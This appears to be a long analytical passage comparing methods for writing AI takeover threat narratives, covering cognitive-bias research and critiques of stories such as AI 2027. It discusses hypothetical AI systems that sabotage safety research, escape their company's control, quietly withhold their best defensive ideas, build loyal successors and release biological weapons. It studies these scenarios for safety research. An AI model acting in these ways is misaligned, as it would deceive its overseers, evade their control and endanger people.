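| Weak evidence | Leaders doubt there is a problem and fear the rival. Which test could settle the matter within weeks? | Leaders have time to investigate but little sense of urgency. Who decides when they have looked hard enough? |
| Strong evidence | Leaders know the model is dangerous but expect the rival to build one too. What proof would persuade the rival to stop? | Leaders can afford to stop. If they carry on, why? If they try to repair the model, how would they know it had worked? |

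The forward chain covered only the top left corner. The bottom right corner is useful because it has neither the race nor the doubt. If people could still lose control there, perhaps because the model is already too profitable or the repair only teaches it to hide better, slowing the race would not be enough.

Suppose the company promises to stop using the model for six weeks whenever tests suggest misalignment. With a two-month lead and weak evidence, it would still be ahead after the pause but might have learned nothing. With the same lead and strong evidence, it would probably need more than six weeks to repair the model, and the rival would overtake it. A company with a year's lead could extend the pause in either case. The promise therefore fails in both short-lead scenarios. A quicker test would help when the evidence is weak, and an agreement with the rival would help when it is strong.

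*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises governments to plan for a range of futures and suggests that tools made for difficult scenarios often work in easier ones. This is partly true here. A quick test designed for the top left corner would also help a company with a long lead, but it wouldn't persuade a rival to stop when the evidence is already strong.

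The two axes are also connected, because a company can use some of its lead to investigate further and get better evidence. A planner might miss this connection because all four corners are plausible, which is the usual check that two axes are independent. The connection raises the question of how much more certain a team becomes with each extra week of investigation, which researchers could start studying now using models they have deliberately made deceptive.

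The grid doesn't cover how the model would gain or keep power, because both axes concern the decision to carry on. Replacing the evidence axis with the country's dependence on the model would produce questions much closer to those that came from working backward, but would lose the ones about testing.

The table compares what the three methods produced from the same example.

| | Forward chain | Endpoint-based method | Two-axis method |
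|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst takes as given | The present, a rival two months behind, and staff who suspect a problem | A misaligned model with power that people can't take back | Two uncertainties and the extremes of each |
| Unknowns the analyst finds | How strong the evidence must be before leaders pause; whether a model can pass on its aims; how it becomes impossible to switch off | Whether one belief could win over everyone the model needs; who would replace its broken chips; when people's last chance to regain control would pass | What would persuade a rival to stop; how much certainty a week of investigation buys; whether people could lose control without a race |
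| What the analyst misses | Other routes to the same end, and whatever happens after the story stops | The race itself, and how the model became misaligned | How the model gains and keeps power, and any force that isn't on an axis |
| Cost | One story, which can take most of a year in full detail | No story, but specialists for every branch, from engineers to political scientists | Four short descriptions, or about four times the work if each becomes a detailed story |

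## What experiments show about noticing gaps

All three methods depend on people noticing what they don't know. Someone working forward has to notice that a step lacks an explanation, and someone working backward has to notice that a cause is missing from the tree. A planner drawing a grid has to notice that an important uncertainty isn't on either axis. Psychologists have studied similar problems for decades, though mostly with household devices and cars.

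### Explaining how things work

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. People gave themselves lower ratings once they had tried to explain.

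In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, Wilson and Marsh (2023) asked 51 students to explain five devices and to "tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps", which is close to what the writer of a forward chain tries to do. The average rating fell from 4.2 to 3.5. It fell most when an explanation contained few causal links, meaning places where one part acts on another. This suggests that people lose confidence partly because their explanation really is thin, which is encouraging for the forward chain.

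But Wilson and Marsh counted incorrect links as well as correct ones. The students' estimates of their accuracy didn't predict the change in ratings once the analysis allowed for how complete they thought their explanations were. A writer who fills a page with invented mechanisms may therefore stay as confident as one who knows the subject. After explaining a flush toilet, 39 per cent of the students lowered their rating and 31 per cent raised it, which suggests that writers working on the same story may not agree about its gaps.

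Rozenblit and Keil found a much smaller effect for narratives, which they tested with film plots. Someone retelling a film can usually put the events in order without explaining why each one led to the next. A writer can do the same with a threat narrative. "The company keeps using the model, the government does nothing, and the model takes control" is easy to follow but doesn't explain how any of it happens. A writer who wants to find stalls should explain how each event produces the next, as the participants had to explain how zippers work. The comparison isn't exact, since people remember film plots but have to invent threat narratives, and inventing events may expose more gaps than recalling them.

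The wording of the question also matters. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) asked some of their 83 students how well they understood various devices in general, and others how well they understood how the devices physically worked. The second wording made the illusion smaller for a zipper and eliminated it for a manual air pump. People asked the general question had probably rated how well they knew what the device was for. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions.

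A critic could make the same mistake with the last step of the race example by judging only whether "the model takes control" is clear. The organiser would probably learn more by asking which machines the model would have to run and who could cut their power.

Even a genuine loss of confidence doesn't show that someone has found a particular gap. In three preregistered experiments, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that people who tried to explain one thing then reported knowing less about unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they felt less sure about how snow forms.

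Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, measured this effect with 74 students, who rated 12 devices, explained six of them and then rated all 12 again. Their ratings fell further for the six devices they hadn't explained than for the six they had. The quality of a student's explanations predicted the drop for the explained devices but not for the others. All the students re-rated the unexplained devices at the end, after six attempts at explanation, so they may simply have become discouraged. It's hard to tell because the experiment had no group that explained nothing.

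Suppose a critic tries and fails to explain how a model would escape from a data centre, then marks that step and the next two as doubtful. Only the first mark comes from trying to explain a step. The organiser should ask the critic to attempt the other two, and to write down the exact link they couldn't supply. Just counting doubtful steps would mix real gaps with a general feeling of ignorance.

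The same feeling could distort the other two methods. An analyst who gets stuck on one branch of a fault tree may start to doubt branches that engineers understand well. A planner who fails to explain one driving force may rank the next one as more uncertain too, so the order of discussion might affect which forces become the axes.

Critics may also find more gaps if they write, but most reviewers of published scenarios only read them. Wilson and Marsh cite work by Johnson and colleagues, who found that people lowered their ratings more after writing out an explanation than after only reflecting on how well they could explain something. Participants in the 2024 scenario workshop also generally found writing more valuable than discussion.

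### Causes missing from a fault tree

The best-known experiment on omissions used fault trees, which break a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six main branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

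Other students saw a tree with three of the six branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have put the failures from those branches under "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and professional mechanics. In the table, the amount due to "other" is what people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and "other" together. The last column shows how much of the removed branches' share ended up under "other".

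| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Due to "other" | Given to "other" | Missing share moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People attributed most of the failures from the omitted causes to the causes still listed. With the first shortened tree, the students raised the battery's share from 26 to 43 per cent. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of the chance that a car would fail to start. An analyst who forgets one route to a catastrophe is therefore likely to underestimate the total risk and to put too much effort into blocking the other routes.

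Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as other people. That seems harsh, since the mechanics accounted for 41 per cent of the missing share, compared with 16 per cent for students given the same tree. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing. The study also compared one group's judgements with another's, without any repair records, so it shows that changing the tree changes people's estimates, but not whether the estimates from the full tree were right.

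Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a set of problems more important when it appeared as two branches instead of one. The backward version of the race example has one cell for officials who don't order a shutdown or whose orders nobody obeys. An analyst who split that cell into bribery, fear and loyalty would probably judge the failure more likely without learning anything new about officials.

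Laurette Dubé-Rioux and J. Edward Russo later found the same bias in professional managers, and that people allow more for missing causes if they first try to think of some. In an experiment reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased than people who knew less, but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

Thinking of extra causes takes little effort, and all three methods could include it. An analyst working back from an endpoint could add several causes under each OR gate before estimating anything. Critics of a forward chain could each write down another way for the story to reach the same end. The two-axis method may need the exercise most, because its four corners cover every combination of the two chosen uncertainties and so look complete, with no box for "other" to remind planners that they left something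 out.

Slovic and colleagues list several kinds of cause that experts have overlooked. At Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Dams and levees gave people a false sense of security that led them to build on flood plains. Floods became rarer but did so much more damage that the average yearly loss increased.

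Analysts could use these cases to question each safeguard in the race example. They could ask what might disable it and the others at the same time, and how people would behave once they trusted it. For example, an emergency shutdown system might make leaders more willing to keep running a model they suspect, much as levees encouraged people to build near rivers.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

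In a *premortem*, a simple endpoint-based exercise, the leader of a project tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly, and each person writes down reasons why. The team doesn't then trace the causes of those causes, as an analyst building a fault tree would. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in a 2007 article in the *Harvard Business Review*.

The only research Klein cited was a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They reported that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Klein wrote that the technique improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the researchers counted the reasons and didn't assess their quality, as *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, points out. The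 extra reasons give people more to check, but all of them could be wrong.

In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. The premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. The solutions may have been good, or writing them down may just have been reassuring. A reassuring repair can make people forget the gap, which is another reason to record stalls before repairing them.

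Neither experiment tested whether people had found the right problems. Gallop and Bischoff came closer in 2016, when they compared techniques for finding risks using 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique a team had used. Because the scenario came from a real case, the panel could also check whether a team had named the serious risks that people missed at the time.

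Teams using a premortem did better than teams using ordinary brainstorming on both measures. This is the most useful result for anyone choosing among the three methods, because it covers accuracy and coverage as well as confidence. Still, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 17 to 25 teams. The experiment supports working backward over listing risks freely, but no team wrote a forward chain, so it doesn't show whether working backward would also beat a careful story written from the present.

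Premortems can introduce their own bias. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, tested the technique on 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, pursuing health goals or solving anagrams. People who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to try to improve their results.

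In the race example, the rival two months behind is an obvious outside cause. Staff at an AI company who imagined losing control of their model might write about that rival before they wrote about their own managers. Outsiders would have less reason to do so, which is an argument for including them. But Gandhi and colleagues studied people explaining their own failures, and researchers may feel less need to protect themselves when the failure is a global catastrophe.

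In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams starting a year-long project listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main concerns, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. An exercise can produce many good objections without changing what anyone works on, so a research organisation would still have to decide which gaps to fund research on.

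The effect on confidence isn't fully reliable either. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce a 2004 finding that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, was much more positive after reviewing 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. The projects were real and the review covered almost eight years, but an organisation's review of a technique it already uses is weaker evidence than an experiment.

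### Why extra detail makes a story persuasive

The chance of two things both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one happening. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge otherwise, an error they called the *conjunction fallacy*. They described a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

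Critics have argued that the Linda question misleads people, who may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. People also make the mistake less often when asked how many out of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. But Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar result with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were typically about three times as high, even though the first question covered a break for any reason. Each forecaster saw only one question, so the contrast between the two couldn't have misled anyone.

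The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe because it supplied a reason. A writer who repairs a stall by adding a reason does much the same. "The government doesn't shut the model down" may puzzle a reader who would accept "The government doesn't shut the model down because the President's advisers are afraid of losing to China". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the government doesn't shut the model down, and that fear of China is the reason in half of those cases. The second sentence then has only a 40 per cent chance of being true, even though it is more convincing.

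A reader who had never thought of the extra reason could reasonably decide that inaction is more likely than it had seemed. But the reader should also ask whether the step would still happen without it, and whether any evidence supports the reason. Otherwise the added reason hides the point where the story stopped being plausible.

Imagining an event can change how likely people think it is, even without added detail. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group tended to think the candidate it had imagined winning was more likely to win. Because of this effect, called the simulation heuristic, the AI Futures Project worries about anchoring on its own scenarios.

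Slovic and colleagues describe a public version of the problem from the 1970s. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned of remote hazards that nobody had observed. People praised them at first, but the debate became heated and "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Someone who publishes a threat narrative to find research questions may similarly persuade readers that the catastrophe is likely, even though the story itself is little evidence that it is.

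Forward chains are the most prone to this problem because the writer spends the longest on a single vivid future. Fault trees use short labels, which give readers much less to picture. The two-axis method spreads the detail over four futures, so readers are somewhat less likely to become attached to one if the writer takes equal care over all four.

Yudkowsky argued that splitting a claim into more stages makes it look too unlikely, which seems to be the opposite effect. Both effects can occur because people tend to judge a story as a whole, by how well its events fit together, whereas multiplying probabilities gives a smaller result with every added stage. People could therefore overestimate the likelihood of six steps when they read them as a story, but underestimate it when they calculate it from the same steps. An organiser could ask for both kinds of judgement and treat a large difference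 between them as a sign that the format is influencing the answers.

### From zippers and cars to AI

A student who can't explain how a zipper works has found a gap in their own knowledge, which a book or an engineer could fill. An AI researcher who can't explain how a model would hold power may have found the same kind of gap, or something that nobody knows. Experiments with household devices can't show whether people can tell the two apart, because somebody already knows how each device works. They provide evidence about whether people notice gaps, but almost no evidence about whether the points where people get stuck in a catastrophe story are real unknowns.

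Expertise may help less than one would hope. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. Slovic and colleagues describe an exercise in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 per cent chance of including the true height, but none of the seven ranges included it.

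Mechanics and engineers also learn from failures. Every week, a mechanic sees cars that won't start and finds out what was wrong. No AI researcher has seen a takeover, so there is less reason to expect researchers to notice missing causes from experience. Experience of misuse is more relevant, because investigators have studied real cyberattacks and poisonings.

Another possible difference is that AI researchers rely heavily on what others know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) suggests that people may overrate their own understanding when they can easily get an answer from a search engine or an AI. A writer who could ask a security specialist how a model might copy itself may feel that they already know. If the writer asks a chatbot instead, a fluent but shallow answer could let them continue the story without filling the gap in their understanding.

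In some ways, people who write threat narratives have better conditions than the students, who worked alone for a few minutes. The AI Futures Project spent months on *AI 2027* and had many reviewers. Reviewers who disagree about AI may also catch things that the others would rather not see, because a sceptic wants to find the step that fails and a worried researcher wants the story to hold together. Having many reviewers helps less if they all read the same polished draft, since none of them can see a branch that was left out.

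No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether AI researchers can find the important gaps in a threat narrative, though one wouldn't be hard to run. The organisers could take a forward chain, remove a safeguard that specialists consider essential, and give the story to a group of AI researchers. Half would read it and mark the steps they doubted. The other half would explain in writing how each step leads to the next before marking anything.

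Comparing the marks within each half would measure agreement, and counting how many people noticed the missing safeguard would partly measure coverage. To test accuracy, the organisers could send every marked step to specialists who hadn't seen the marks and ask whether anyone already knows the answer. They could also repeat the experiment with an endpoint-based group and a two-axis group, using a past disaster that the participants didn't recognise, so that the organisers would know what had gone wrong, as with the torpedo.

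## Published takeover stories and the steps readers doubt

Until someone runs such an experiment, published takeover stories allow a rougher test. Readers have criticised several of them in public, so it's possible to check whether the critics doubt the same steps. Some of the early steps can also be checked against events, because their predicted dates have passed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, supporters of detailed scenarios argue that the format forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Critics do tend to name one, but two critics of the same story often name different steps.

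### Four stories in outline

*AI 2027* is the most detailed published takeover story. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, retold it in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (episode *50*, 2026). In late 2027, the leading American company has an AI that seems to be sabotaging research into its safety. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

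In the race ending, which the writers thought more likely, the company carries on. The AI builds a successor that is loyal to it, and the company and the government hand over more and more decisions because the AI makes them so well. The United States and China both let robots build factories in special zones. By 2030 people still formally approve some things but have no real power, and the AI kills almost all of them with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few extra months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and the resulting system turns out to be loyal.

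Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) is first on the list in LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*. In the story, a company's AI develops its own goals, copies itself to outside computers and releases a biological weapon. As Lifland remembers it, the AI also has a vaccine and gives it only to countries that agree to help it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their fictional AI, Sable, escapes its company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases a virus that causes cancer. People then depend on Sable for treatments while it builds the machines that will replace them.

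Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) describes a much slower failure, with no single decisive event such as an AI escaping or a vote going the wrong way. People train AI to improve things they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, which isn't quite the same as the number of crimes. AI systems take over more of the economy, the measurements drift further from what people want, and people gradually lose the ability to change course.

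### Which steps the critics doubt

Most critical replies to *AI 2027* are about its speed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument *Monday AI Radar 18* summarises, expects "lossy self-improvement" instead of an intelligence explosion. He thinks AI will become central to AI research, but that as companies add more agents and computing power, more of their effort will be wasted or repeated. *AI 2027*'s own writers had doubts about the speed too. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four futures in five would move more slowly.

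In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed the story's ending and left its speed aside. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to put air filters and disease sensors in people's buildings.

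Buterin estimated that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction. That would just about stop even measles, which each infected person passes to roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. The three numbers are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. An AI designing a weapon would also know about the filters. But Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose.

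His argument also requires that some police and health authorities remain outside the AI's control, that the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and that people still want to defend themselves. He thinks all three conditions are achievable, and admits he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in that ending and calls the race ending the only realistic path in the story.

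Unlike Buterin, who questions whether the AI in the race ending could kill everyone, Lifland doubts that it would choose to. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

Lifland also doubts the escape in stories like Clymer's. A few companies own most of the powerful chips, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside those companies. The more widely it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice and rally people against it. An AI that stayed inside could take over the company and then the government, as the one in *AI 2027* does. He thinks escape makes the most sense for an AI that can't pass its aims on to its successor and so has little to lose. Lifland is the only critic in this group who was discussing Clymer's story directly, but Buterin's objection to the biological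 weapon also applies to it.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tested the book by Yudkowsky and Soares and *AI 2027* against the record of 2023 to 2025. He found no sustained self-improvement, no strategic awareness in AI systems acting on their own, and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. This is weak evidence against a story set in the future, since most of these things weren't expected by then. He also treats both works as saying that disaster is almost certain, but *AI 2027* has two endings partly to avoid giving that impression.

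A critic in the effective altruism movement had attacked an earlier version of Yudkowsky's story, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the products to form a tiny factory. The critic argued that new weapons need special equipment, raw materials and repeated tests as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about 15 years to get from initial design to large-scale production. Even a superintelligent AI would need experiments to test its germ, and would have to hide them. The critic also asked how an AI would learn to lead large groups of people, which many intelligent humans never manage, and complained that takeover stories tend to treat such skills as part of the definition of advanced AI.

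The gradual stories have a different weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them for leaving out mechanisms, and describes one such story in which AI comes to run society without people ever challenging it. Christiano's story depends on the same step, though the objection isn't aimed specifically at his essay.

| Story | Critic | Step in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
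| *AI 2027* | Lambert | AI improves itself faster and faster | More agents bring more waste and repetition |
| *AI 2027* | Buterin | A biological weapon kills almost everyone | Other people would have powerful AI for defence |
| *AI 2027* | MIRI | The slowdown works | It depends on too much luck |
| Clymer | Lifland | The AI gains power by escaping | Most chips belong to a few companies, and it might get caught |
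| Clymer | Buterin, by extension | A biological weapon cripples the world | Same as for *AI 2027* |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | El Louadi | AI improves itself and resists correction | Nobody had observed either by November 2025 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Effective altruist critic, on the earlier version | The AI quickly invents a new weapon | Weapons need equipment, materials and tests |
| Christiano | *Why do we need social singularity?*, on gradual stories | AI takes over decisions and nobody objects | The mechanism is missing |

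### How far the critics agree

No two critics in the table doubt the same step of the same story, though Christiano's story has only one critic. The three critics of *AI 2027* each doubt a different step, and Buterin rejects an ending that MIRI accepts as realistic. Critics of different stories sometimes doubt the same kind of step. Lambert and El Louadi both doubt rapid self-improvement, and Buterin and the effective altruist both doubt the weapon.

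The table probably understates how much critics agree, because people write about the objection that interests them most. Buterin also expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he left the timing out because others were already arguing about it. A critic's silence about a step is therefore weak evidence that they accept it, and measuring agreement requires asking every critic about every step.

Some readers disagree only because they apply different standards of evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including persuasion, self-preservation and strategic deception. On the same evidence, all eight are at least weakly plausible by lenient standards, but only strategic deception is by strict ones.

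The order changes less than the ratings do when the standards change. Strategic deception comes first or joint first under strict, lenient and intermediate standards, and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) comes last or joint last. An organiser might therefore get more agreement by asking critics for the weakest step in a story than by asking them to mark every step they doubt.

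The team's doubts don't match the critics' very well. Lifland told AXRP that the team had chosen the AI's aims partly by arguing in front of a whiteboard, and he gave the particular aims in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. He said he was confused about how likely alignment is to succeed. When the interviewer asked why an AI would manage to align its successor at the first attempt when its makers had failed, Lifland said it could put perhaps a thousand times as much thinking into the problem as people could. It might also have an easier job, since it only has to pass on aims it already has. These are reasonable guesses, but he wasn't sure of them. Buterin and Lambert said little or nothing about this part of the story. A writer who wants to find the steps where a story stops being plausible should probably mark the guesses before critics read it.

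### How an argument about defences produced a question

Kokotajlo's answer to Buterin and the discussion below it contain some objections that lead to research and others that only show that two people see AI differently.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular weapon, provided that a rival company had a loyal AI, but he doubted that any would. In the race ending, nobody learns to make loyal AI in time, and the leading AI does most of the research, including on defences. It could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it.

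Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI might accelerate AI research, suggested a way to catch an AI that was holding back. The company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of holding back. Kokotajlo wasn't convinced, because outsiders could easily list reforms to stop OpenAI gaining too much power, and OpenAI wasn't carrying them out, yet few people took this as proof of bad intentions.

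Lukas Finnveden replied that a company's staff have far more control over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the entire staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining a company where the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were worried.

By this point their disagreement had moved from germs to whether people can distinguish an AI that hides its best ideas from one that has different priorities. Researchers could study this now by training one model to withhold good ideas, leaving another alone, and seeing whether experts can tell which is which. They would need the second model for comparison, because if it also misses ten of the experts' 50 ideas, ten gaps in the first model's list wouldn't show that it is withholding anything.

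The same discussion also raised the question of how dangerous it would be for defenders to be six months behind the leading AI. Kokotajlo thought they would probably lose. Davidson thought the delay might be tolerable, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. An engineer could at least estimate how long it would take to fit a city with sensors and filters, and how much of that work AI could speed up.

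The researcher Abram Demski made an objection that is much harder to test. He argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any we can think of. He may be right, but no defence could answer the objection, because the AI could always be clever enough to get around it. Studying filters therefore can't refute the objection, and anyone who accepts it has no reason to study them.

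Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions some people develop while using chatbots. His doubt also reflects a gloomy outlook, but historians could investigate it by checking how often societies have built defences before the first disaster.

Kokotajlo conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the clean strike in the story, which was kept simple partly to save words. He also asked Buterin to write an alternative of a few pages, running to about 2035, in which misaligned AI had won the trust of political and corporate leaders but still couldn't take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck when he had to say who built the defensive tools, and when. The request is a good use of a forward chain because it makes the critic explain a doubt in as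 much detail as the original story. Lifland told AXRP that the alternative scenarios people submitted were less exciting than the group had hoped.

### Priorities that came from the stories

Buterin based his priorities on the step he doubted. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, but he also wants governments to make the world harder to attack and to avoid relying on one dominant AI, even if its makers mean well. If defence fails mainly when one developer gets far ahead, helping a well-meaning company win the race could increase the danger.

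Lifland says he and his co-authors tried for some time to write a hopeful ending to *AI 2027* in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find believable government decisions that would allow enough time, so the published ending depends on luck. MIRI criticized the same ending, which makes this the clearest case of a critic and a story's own authors doubting the same thing.

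The group's next big scenario was largely about that problem. Axios reported in July 2026 that the group recommends an agreement among the major powers to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The lack of verification technology, which the group had noticed while drafting, was part of the same problem.

The group adjusted its model of when advanced AI would arrive after Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found faults in it. Lifland accepted some of titotal's specific points but rejected the wider argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. One critique can therefore include corrections that any forecaster could use, along with a broader disagreement that corrections won't resolve.

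A step that hardly anyone doubts can also point to a priority. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the leading company's *model weights*, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. None of the critics in the table objects to this. The AI Futures Project wrote that a theft in early 2026 could have sped up China's AI research by nearly 50 per cent. At that time, the fictional company could keep out only low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and protection against a determined government was "barely on the horizon". In the story, the theft narrows the American lead and makes it harder for the company to stop when it finds signs of misalignment. Protecting the weights is an obvious priority, but someone who looked only at the steps readers doubt would miss it.

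The critics also can't question steps that a story leaves out. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published a separate account of how an AI company's chief executive could quietly seize power, an outcome it said "didn't quite happen" in *AI 2027*.

### Which doubts events have tested

Critics who doubted the speed of *AI 2027* looked right at first and wrong later. Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI was 2027 when the group began its first draft, 2028 when the scenario came out and the end of 2029 by August 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the things it could measure at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

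One reason was that AI had sped up research less than the authors had assumed. In a randomised trial by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers had taken longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. But company revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, and most of the predictions without numbers were on course.

The estimates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo changed his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect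 that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers it would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers.

The people who had studied the speed of self-improvement most closely changed their estimates by years in both directions, which suggests that it was a real unknown and not just something the critics hadn't read about. El Louadi's argument that nobody had seen AI improve itself has lost most of its force in a year. Lambert's objection is harder to dismiss, because he was describing what happens as companies add more agents, and one doubling of speed doesn't show that the next will come as easily.

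Events have also weakened one of Kokotajlo's replies to Buterin. He had said he would feel more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during rapid AI self-improvement. *AI 2027* put the other companies three to nine months behind, but by early 2026 the group thought the gap between the top American companies was two months at most. Lifland explained that the draft dated from when OpenAI seemed clearly ahead, and that changing the number of leading companies would have meant rewriting much of the story.

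However, Kokotajlo asked for both a close race and a loyal AI at one or more of those companies, and he thought competition would make a loyal AI unlikely. The gap could also widen again once AI does most of the research.

Christiano has moved towards the faster stories. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress, thinks a takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, people will have much less time to correct course than in his 2019 story. Many others remain sceptical of such short timelines.

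Nearly all the evidence so far concerns the early steps. *AI 2027 Tracker*, a separate count from April 2026, found 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four behind schedule. The other 22 were just emerging or not yet testable. Nobody can check Buterin's doubt about the biological weapon this way, because only an attack would fully test it.

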